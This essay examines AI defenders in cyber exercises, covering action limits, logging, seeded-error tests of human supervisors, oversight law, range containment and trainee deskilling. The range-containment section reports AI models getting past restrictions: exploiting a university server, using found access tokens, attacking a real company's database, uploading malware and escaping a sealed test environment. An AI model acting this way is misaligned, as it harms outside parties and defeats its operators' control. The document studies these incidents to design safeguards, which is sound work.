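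Reversing an automated response does not always undo its effects. If an agent isolates a hospital's login server, staff may be able to reconnect it in a minute, but doctors will have been without patient records in the meantime. A sensible precaution is to list the machines that the agent may not isolate without a person's approval, such as login servers, backups and the machines that control the agent. An attacker who learns which machines are listed will want to hide on them, so the agent still needs milder options for those machines, such as blocking a single connection.

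Agents also need a limit on how many machines they can isolate in a given time, because the thresholds above treat each alert separately and mistakes often come together. A harmless software update could set off the same false alert on 200 laptops. Isolating them all would bring the company to a halt and do far more harm than 200 separate mistakes spread over a year. Requiring the agent to ask a person after the fifth isolation in an hour would prevent it from doing this on its own, but would also slow its response to malware that really was spreading to 200 laptops.

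These limits work best as restrictions on the agent's permissions. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of online forms, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. An agent on a network could isolate a server through the same kind of mistake, unless its account cannot do so until a person releases a temporary credential. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend such credentials for high-impact actions and advise against letting agents change their own permissions.

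Some of the agencies' advice suits office software better than an AI defender. They advise that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That is usually safe for an agent that handles invoices, but an AI defender that stopped whenever it was unsure would let some attacks run, with a loss of *H* each time. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would exclude most of what AI defenders do in exercises.

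### Seeing what the agent did

A person can only undo an action they know about. Lohn and colleagues, who interviewed 23 experts, say the agent must record its decisions and the reasons for them, show its operators the current state of the network, and let them redirect it or shut it down.

The record is useful only if the agent cannot change it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change almost any file. An insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and comparing the agents' reports with independent records. They also warn that logs of an agent's work can be so long and repetitive that people struggle to find what matters.

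Even complete logs may not explain an agent's decision. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent trained by reinforcement learning stores what it has learned as numbers in a neural network, which people find hard to interpret. A supervisor who sees such an agent restore a server may not be able to tell whether the agent has found an intruder or made a mistake.

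*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a display that helps with part of this problem by replaying an agent's training in the CybORG simulator one step at a time. Each step shows the attacker's and defender's actions beside two diagrams of the network, one with the agent's belief about each machine and one with the machine's true state. If the agent restored a healthy machine, a developer can see whether it believed the machine was infected or restored it despite a correct belief. The display also charts how often the agent used each action, which helps a developer spot an agent that keeps repeating the same one.

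CybORGView works only after training has finished, so nobody can use it to supervise an agent in action. Tholl and colleagues do not report testing whether it helps people find mistakes. It would also have to work differently on a company's network, where nobody knows the true state of every machine. But on a cyber range, the organisers know much of that state from the red team's records, so a similar display could be useful in a debriefing.

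### Testing the supervisors

An exercise can test supervision with seeded errors, which are mistakes that the white team deliberately places in the agent's work. For example, the agent might isolate a healthy mail server and give a plausible reason, or declare an infected laptop clean. The white team has to keep a list of these errors so that it can reverse any that the trainees miss and exclude the lost points from the score.

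Judging how well a team separates an agent's good actions from its bad ones requires two counts. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions, 20 of which are seeded errors.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong actions caught, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Correct actions needlessly overridden, out of 180 | 44 | 4 |

Team A caught more errors, but it also reversed 40 more correct actions, which may have let attackers back in. Team A did better only if missing an error does more than ten times as much harm as reversing a correct action. A team that reversed every action would catch all 20 errors, but it would also make the agent useless.

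A third measure is the time from a wrong action until the team reverses it. Errors that nobody catches have to count as lasting until the end of the exercise. If they were left out, a team that caught only the two most obvious errors, each within a minute, would look like the fastest.

The fourth measure is how a team copes without the agent. Organisers could switch the agent off without warning and check whether the team knows which machines it has isolated and which repairs it has left unfinished. They could then compare the team's detection and repair times with those of a team that never had an agent. If the first team is slower, it may have lost practice or lost track of the network while the agent was running.

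One exercise gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a team catches. If a team catches 14 errors out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. The errors in the example are also unusually frequent, at one action in ten. If the agent is normally wrong once in a hundred actions, people will probably catch a smaller share in ordinary work, because they tend to miss rare errors. Seeding 20 errors at the lower rate would require 2,000 actions, and checking them at four minutes each would take 133 hours, or just under seven hours for each of 20 people. A large exercise could do this by pooling results from several teams.

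Researchers measured the first two quantities for advice in the Microsoft trial and the experiment with uncrewed vehicles. Participants in both studies judged a recommendation on a screen, but a blue team may have to notice that an agent has already done something wrong.

Neither experiment measured how long people took to reverse a wrong action or how they coped after losing the software. The Swedish tests on the CRATE range didn't measure these either, because the agents there worked without a human supervisor. The AI teams in the student competitions had little human help, so we can learn almost nothing about supervision from their results.

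### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require them to approve each action in advance, so an agent that acts without prior approval could comply if people can step in.

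Many AI defenders fall outside this requirement. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which probably exempts an agent built only for Locked Shields. A company that sells the same agent to ordinary businesses could not rely on that exemption. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a power grid, a water supply or critical digital infrastructure, but recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that both defends against intruders and controls grid equipment is harder to classify, because cybersecurity is not its only purpose.

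The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

Much of the US guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and much of it is unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* announces sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) By October 2026, the project had published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no controls for agents. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile directly addresses the use of AI in cyber defence and, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, stresses the need for human oversight.

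In October 2026, NIST published ten principles for giving AI agents identities and permissions. They include bringing people in when the stakes rise and recording actions in a form the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten.

The other, which NIST published with two US security agencies, contains ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test agents. It introduces the term "control incident" for cases in which an agent breaks its operator's rules by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include regular drills and ways to block or shut down an agent quickly. Developers should also confirm that they have contained an agent before it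 resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Exercise organisers could adopt most of these practices, since they also let agents work for hours with little supervision.

The joint guidance from the six national agencies is the most directly useful of these documents for a SOC, but it leaves each organisation to decide which actions are high-impact. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues called for policy guidance on how trustworthy an agent must be before it may make decisions that carry a given level of risk. An organisation that wants a number still has to estimate *C* and *H* itself.

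NIST also plans to update its general incident-response guidance. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For such failures, limits that take effect before the agent acts are more useful than a stop button.

### Keeping agents inside the range

On a properly isolated range, an agent's worst mistake damages machines that the organisers can rebuild. In October 2026, Anthropic reported how its models had behaved in tests and internal work involving live websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as set and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. In one evaluation, a model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server,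 and used that flaw to complete its calculations. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photo was taken. It could not click on a government property map, so it found access tokens and queried the map's server directly, as Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but the US government told AI companies that they must now notify affected parties and address such incidents, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The calculations and the photo were unrelated to fighting intruders. An AI defender has much more reason to examine unfamiliar machines and to keep going when something blocks it. For example, Anthropic's agents scanned the attackers' real servers at a student competition.

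Earlier incidents happened in tests that were much more like an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into fictional companies' networks. The models were told they had no Internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One fictional company shared its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. In another test, Claude uploaded a malicious program to a public library of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

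The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Such accidents were therefore rare, but the six runs affected three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search found four models that had reached the open Internet this way.

A cyber range could fail in the same way. If it imitates the Internet with addresses that have real owners, an open connection to the real Internet would send a defender's scans to those owners. Closing the connection may not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

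Anthropic now asks its outside testers to take several precautions, and most would suit an exercise with AI defenders. The test network should have no Internet access by default. Its only outside link should lead to the AI model, and the keys for that link should be stored elsewhere. Testers should check these settings before every run. They should also have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. A monitor should follow the agent's actions live and end the run if the agent leaves the permitted area.

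Testers should also give the agent the boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet". If they instead tell it that there is no internet access and this turns out to be wrong, the agent may treat real systems as part of the simulation.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that the task is possible, because an agent that cannot reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere. Exercise organisers cannot fully follow this advice because the red team's job is to break the blue team's services, so an AI defender will often find a machine unreachable. It may then look for another route, and the range has to block any route that leads outside.

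Isolating the range from the internet makes an exercise less realistic, because defenders normally download updates and look things up online. Organisers could copy the necessary updates and manuals onto the range. If an agent needs anything else, organisers could let it reach a short list of outside addresses through a monitored gateway.

Checking logs afterwards is too slow to replace these measures. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks. The police say Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic has since cut off live Internet access for all its internal evaluations.

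## Should trainees practise with AI defenders?

Trainees who share an exercise with an AI defender get less practice. Suppose a trainee would handle 40 incidents in a day without AI. If an AI teammate deals with 30 of them, the trainee handles only 10 and spends the rest of the day checking the AI's work. Mixed training is worth the lost practice only if trainees learn something from the AI that they would not learn by defending the network themselves.

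Supporters can argue that people learn to check an AI by seeing it fail, that teams learn to divide work with it, that supervising it is a separate skill, and that exercises should resemble the job. These claims are independent of one another, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside cyber defence.

### Seeing the AI fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Software raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair, but the students could also check the readings themselves. The researchers warned all of them that the software might fail. For half the students, it missed two of ten faults during training, and an experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute session. For the other half, it caught all ten.

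In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups had only about ten people each, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the software named the wrong fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, with no real difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely while the software was silent.

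People therefore seem to learn which function of the software fails rather than become more careful in general. An exercise in which the AI only misses attacks would probably not prepare trainees for an AI that isolates the wrong server, so organisers need to seed both kinds of error. The training may also go out of date quickly, because a new model can fail in ways that the old one did not.

Another result supports staging failures in exercises. When the software missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice). The other students had learned from a single failure to watch the readings. That failure soon became obvious on the simulated spacecraft, but in a SOC, an attack that the AI has cleared may stay hidden for weeks, so analysts can't rely on learning this way at work. In an exercise, the white team knows about every seeded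 error and can show it to the trainees the same day.

However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiment is compatible with this conclusion. Training made students less likely to overlook the missed fault, but some trained students still did, and most students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

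Trainees could also become too suspicious of the AI. According to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, trust can drop sharply after people see an AI make an error, although obvious errors sometimes help people judge the AI better over time. Bahner and her co-authors did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Their experiment is good evidence that people learn from failures, but because they tested everyone on the same day as the training, it doesn't show whether people still apply the lesson a month later.

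### Dividing the work

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. Each team had two participants and a pilot. The researchers introduced the pilot as a computer program, but it was a person in another room following a script.

Ten teams received ordinary training. Another ten also learned that the agent was still in development and prone to mistakes. During their practice mission, the agent replied late. The last ten practised with an agent that shared information early and asked for anything missing after 20 seconds instead of 60. All the teams then flew five 40-minute missions with the same, slower agent.

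The agent sometimes failed during these missions, for example by setting the wrong altitude or repeatedly asking for information it already had. In the failure closest to cyber defence, a simulated attacker hijacked the drone. The agent flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course, and the team had to notice and raise the alarm.

Teams that had practised with the prompt agent overcame more of the agent's failures than teams with ordinary training. They also volunteered more information per request they made. One practice mission apparently created a habit that lasted through several hours of work. The researchers had also expected this training to help with equipment failures, but they found no benefit. Each group faced only 30 agent failures, so the result needs to be replicated.

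The teams told about the agent's limits performed no better than those with ordinary training. After the last mission, they agreed more strongly that they trusted the agent, but a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. A briefing about the AI's weaknesses, like the warning in the spacecraft experiment, seems to be a poor substitute for practice.

This study suggests that organisers should pay attention to how an AI defender communicates in training. It could report every isolation immediately and ask early for facts that only people know, such as whether the IT department has planned maintenance. Trainees might then start offering such facts unprompted, though nobody appears to have tested this on a blue team.

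### Supervision as a skill

Some evidence from cyber defence supports the claim that supervising needs separate practice. The professional analysts in the Microsoft trial knew how to investigate an email, yet they often missed attacks that the agent had cleared. But nobody in that trial trained to supervise the agent, so the trial does not show that practice would have helped.

In the spacecraft experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked, on average, 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. This suggests that trainers could teach people to check more, but that may not be enough, because about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to refute it.

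Those students needed to understand the system better. Similarly, an analyst in a SOC might open the login records but not recognise the signs of a stolen password. Practice in checking an AI might get the analyst to open the records, but learning to interpret them takes practice in investigating attacks. Trainees can get that practice without an AI, and probably get more of it that way.

### Training for the actual job

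AI already closes alerts in some SOCs, and every blue team at Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 had an AI assistant. Trainees who never practise with such tools will have to learn about them at work, where mistakes do more harm. This is a sensible reason to include AI in a training programme, but not enough to decide how much to include or when to introduce it.

Realism is not always good for learning. The experiment by Dutt and colleagues suggests that practising with unrealistically frequent attacks can make people better at spotting them. An exercise with an AI teammate may closely resemble the job but still be a bad way to learn the parts that the AI does.

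### What people stop practising

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sets out the classic objection to automation, using industrial plants where people took over when automatic control failed. At such moments something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator has to do something unusual. Bainbridge argued that the operator therefore needs to be more skilled than average and to have less other work. Yet automation removes much of the everyday practice that builds skill.

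The same could happen to junior analysts. They learn partly by working through simple alerts, which are the easiest for an AI to close. If the AI handles those, an analyst might have to investigate an attack the AI couldn't handle without having investigated many ordinary ones.

A school experiment with nearly a thousand mathematics students shows that help during practice can reduce learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes the experiment, and the number of students comes from a summary of the trial, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. One group practised with ordinary GPT-4. After the researchers took it away, these students performed 17% worse than students who had never had it. The researchers suggest that the students had used it as a crutch.

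The harm largely disappeared in another group that used a version of GPT-4 with safeguards to protect learning, so the AI's design matters a great deal. An AI defender that finds an intruder, isolates the computer and then explains why is more like the ordinary GPT-4, because the trainee receives the answer before doing the work.

FutureEd describes a newer working paper on the same problem, the June 2026 *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Its title is a useful warning for exercise organisers, who may take a faster response with AI as evidence of better training.

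Experienced people could instead lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

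A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
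| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group, although they had expected the AI to leave a lasting improvement.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error in the Norwegian study includes a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors also had well over a year more experience by the last period. The Norwegian study could not have detected whether they would have improved more without AI, because every doctor used it.

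Searching for a polyp is somewhat like monitoring a console, since both require people to notice something that is often absent, but much less like deciding whether to shut down a server. Scientific American reports evidence that software engineers, whose work is closer to an analyst's, also lose skills.

Unaided skill still matters because an AI defender is less dependable than a tool like a pocket calculator. If it runs on a model outside the network, an attacker who cuts the connection also removes the defender. Even when the AI works, its supervisor needs enough skill to recognise a bad decision.

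These objections apply mainly to AI teammates. Trainees who compete against an AI team lose no practice, but they don't learn to supervise or work with an AI.

### Three studies of cyber trainees

Recent studies of cybersecurity students test parts of this argument. *T1GER* (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, 2026) redesigned an exercise that a commercial SOC uses to train new analysts. *EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) gave students AI characters to work with.

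| | T1GER | EduSOC | AgentBnB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 144 | 50 | 4 |
| Role of AI | None | Colleagues who answer questions | Teammates and a tutor |
| Comparison group | Yes, chosen at random | No | No |
| Knowledge test | Afterwards | Before and after | Afterwards |
| Test weeks later | No | No | No |

In the T1GER trial, two groups of students used the SOC's own SIEM interface and real data to investigate an attack on Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Both groups had the same 16 tasks and up to 90 minutes. One group did the original exercise, with an experienced analyst in the room to answer questions. The other used T1GER, which offered written hints, explained each answer immediately and displayed a leaderboard. Students lost a point for each hint they used, and they used only about two each.

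The T1GER group found the exercise more motivating and less mentally demanding. Among those who finished in time, the T1GER group took 65 minutes on average and the others took 73. But the T1GER group did not score higher on the 12-question test. The averages add up to about 6.7 correct answers with T1GER and 7.1 without.

Glas and colleagues go too far in describing the knowledge outcomes as equivalent. On questions about applying the lessons to other alerts, the T1GER group averaged 44% and the control group 54%. This difference is not reliable after allowing for the number of outcomes tested, but the true loss could plausibly be as large as 20 percentage points. Neither group was tested beforehand, so nobody knows how much either learned.

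In T1GER, which contains no AI, software replaced an experienced analyst's help without a clear loss of knowledge among students, who preferred the software. An AI tutor might do the same in mixed training, but students' enthusiasm would be weak evidence of what they had learned.

EduSOC gives students a stream of simulated alerts and lets them question five AI colleagues, such as a network specialist and someone who manages user accounts. The AI colleagues are told what happened but instructed not to reveal whether an alert is real. They point students to the right kind of evidence, and the students decide whether to escalate. The AI colleagues are not AI defenders, because the students make the defensive decisions.

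After 90 minutes, average scores on a ten-question test rose from 6.50 to 7.38. Nearly all the gain came from the 19 postgraduate security students, who improved from 6.00 to 7.95. The two undergraduate groups improved by 0.09 and 0.30, which could easily be due to chance. The questions were the same both times, so some students may have remembered them or discussed them with others.

Confidence rose most among the management undergraduates, whose knowledge rose least. If they had gone on to supervise a real AI defender, they would have felt more capable without knowing much more. Some students also found the AI colleagues vague or inconsistent, or did not know which one to ask.

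AgentBnB is closer to mixed training. It turns *Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game about responding to attacks, into a chat with AI teammates, and adds a tutor that searches a small library of security articles. The teammates are supposed to wait at first, then ask the player to explain a choice, then give stronger hints, and reveal the full solution only at the end or once the player has met the objectives.

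All four players answered all three quiz questions correctly, but the quiz was very easy. One question asked which stage of an attack comes first, and one of the options was "Initial Compromise". The players took no test beforehand, so their perfect scores are not evidence of learning.

The players said they would be more likely to use the AI version than the cards to prepare for a job interview (4.25 versus 2.25 out of 5). However, they did not have the cards during the study, and they read in the question that the card game needed a group and a human facilitator. Someone studying alone would prefer the version that supplies the other players. Anwar and Liu treat the pilot as a first step and plan larger comparisons.

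### A programme in four stages

The two sides disagree more about what trainees should be able to do without an AI than about whether they should ever use one. A programme could have trainees practise both with and without an AI, and measure their skill in each case.

The training would start with trainees investigating and stopping several attacks without AI. This gives the organisers a baseline for later results and shows who is ready to supervise. In Higgins and colleagues' study, students with more security training gained much more from the exercise. Trainees who cannot yet tell a stolen password from a forgotten one should probably practise that before working with AI.

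Next, trainees would work with an AI that makes seeded errors. It should sometimes miss an attack, sometimes give a false diagnosis and sometimes take a harmful action, because experience with one kind of failure may not prepare trainees for another. Errors could be frequent at first and rarer later, so that trainees also experience long periods in which the AI is right. Trainees should know that the AI makes mistakes, but not when it will make them.

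Trainees should record their own decision before they see the AI's, at least in the early sessions, so that they keep some of the practice they would otherwise lose. Working this way is slower than real work, and some attacks need a faster response, so later sessions should let the AI act first.

The organisers should go through every seeded error with the trainees soon after each session. Otherwise, a trainee who accepts a wrong verdict and sees no harm may conclude that checking is unnecessary. The organisers should also point out correct actions that the trainee overrode, because trainees who are penalised only for trusting the AI will learn to reject everything it does.

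In the third stage, the organisers would withdraw the AI. Following Bainbridge's argument, they should first do this in the middle of an attack, when taking over is hardest. The trainees would then defend a network on their own for a whole session.

The last stage is an unaided retest several weeks later, with attacks the trainees have not seen. A test on the final afternoon mostly measures what people can do while the exercise is fresh in their minds, but employers care more about what an analyst can do months after the course. None of the three studies of cyber students included a delayed test.

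### A randomised trial of the programme

Researchers could test whether the programme works by randomly assigning trainees to three groups after the baseline test. Each group would have four practice sessions of the same length, with the same attacks and the same amount of help from trainers.

| Group | Four practice sessions |
|---|---|
| No AI | All four without AI |
| AI throughout | All four with an AI, without seeded errors |
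| Full programme | Two with an AI that makes seeded errors, one in which the organisers withdraw it, one without AI |

The main comparison would be between the full programme and no AI. The middle group would show whether the precautions matter, or whether any practice with AI has the same effect.

Six weeks later, everyone would take two tests in random order, one working without AI and one supervising an AI that makes some mistakes. The group that had trained without AI would first need a short introduction to the software, or it might do worse just because the controls were unfamiliar. The tests should be scored by software or by markers who do not know which group each trainee was in. The researchers should also ask how much trainees used AI during the six weeks, since that could affect their unaided skills.

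The unaided test would measure attacks found, false alarms and time to repair the damage. The test with AI would also count how many of the AI's errors trainees caught and how often they overrode it needlessly. Questionnaires could measure motivation, but should not be used to judge whether the programme had succeeded.

The programme would be worth adopting if its trainees supervised the AI better than the group trained without AI and defended no worse on their own. If they supervised better but defended worse, the choice would depend on how often the AI was likely to be unavailable. If they supervised no better, organisers could leave the AI out and save a lot of work.

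Researchers would have to decide in advance how much loss of unaided skill still counts as "no worse". Glas and colleagues calculated that they needed 99 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. That would be six percentage points if the share of attacks found had a standard deviation of 15 points across trainees. About the same number of people per group would be enough to rule out a loss that large, provided the training really caused none.

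Adjusting for trainees' baseline scores can reduce the required sample. If *r* is the correlation between baseline and final scores, the adjustment multiplies the sample size by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.6, the trial would need about 64 people per group instead of 99. To allow for one in five dropping out before the retest, it would need to recruit 80 per group, or 240 in total.

A single SOC would take too long to provide that many trainees. The one that worked with Glas and her co-authors had trained about 30 junior analysts in 18 months, so it would need around 12 years. But the researchers recruited 157 students from courses at two universities, so three or four universities could be enough. Students would suit a first trial because they resemble the beginners who would take such a course, though studying the loss of existing skills would require a trial with working analysts.

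The easiest trial to start with would use people who train individually, each with a separate copy of the network. Members of a team affect one another's results, so a trial of teams needs more people. With teams of four and a modest correlation of 0.2 between teammates' scores, the number of people needed rises from 240 to 384. Locked Shields has 4,000 participants but only 16 teams, which is far too few for such a trial. Comparing eight teams with eight would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, much larger than any training course is likely to achieve.
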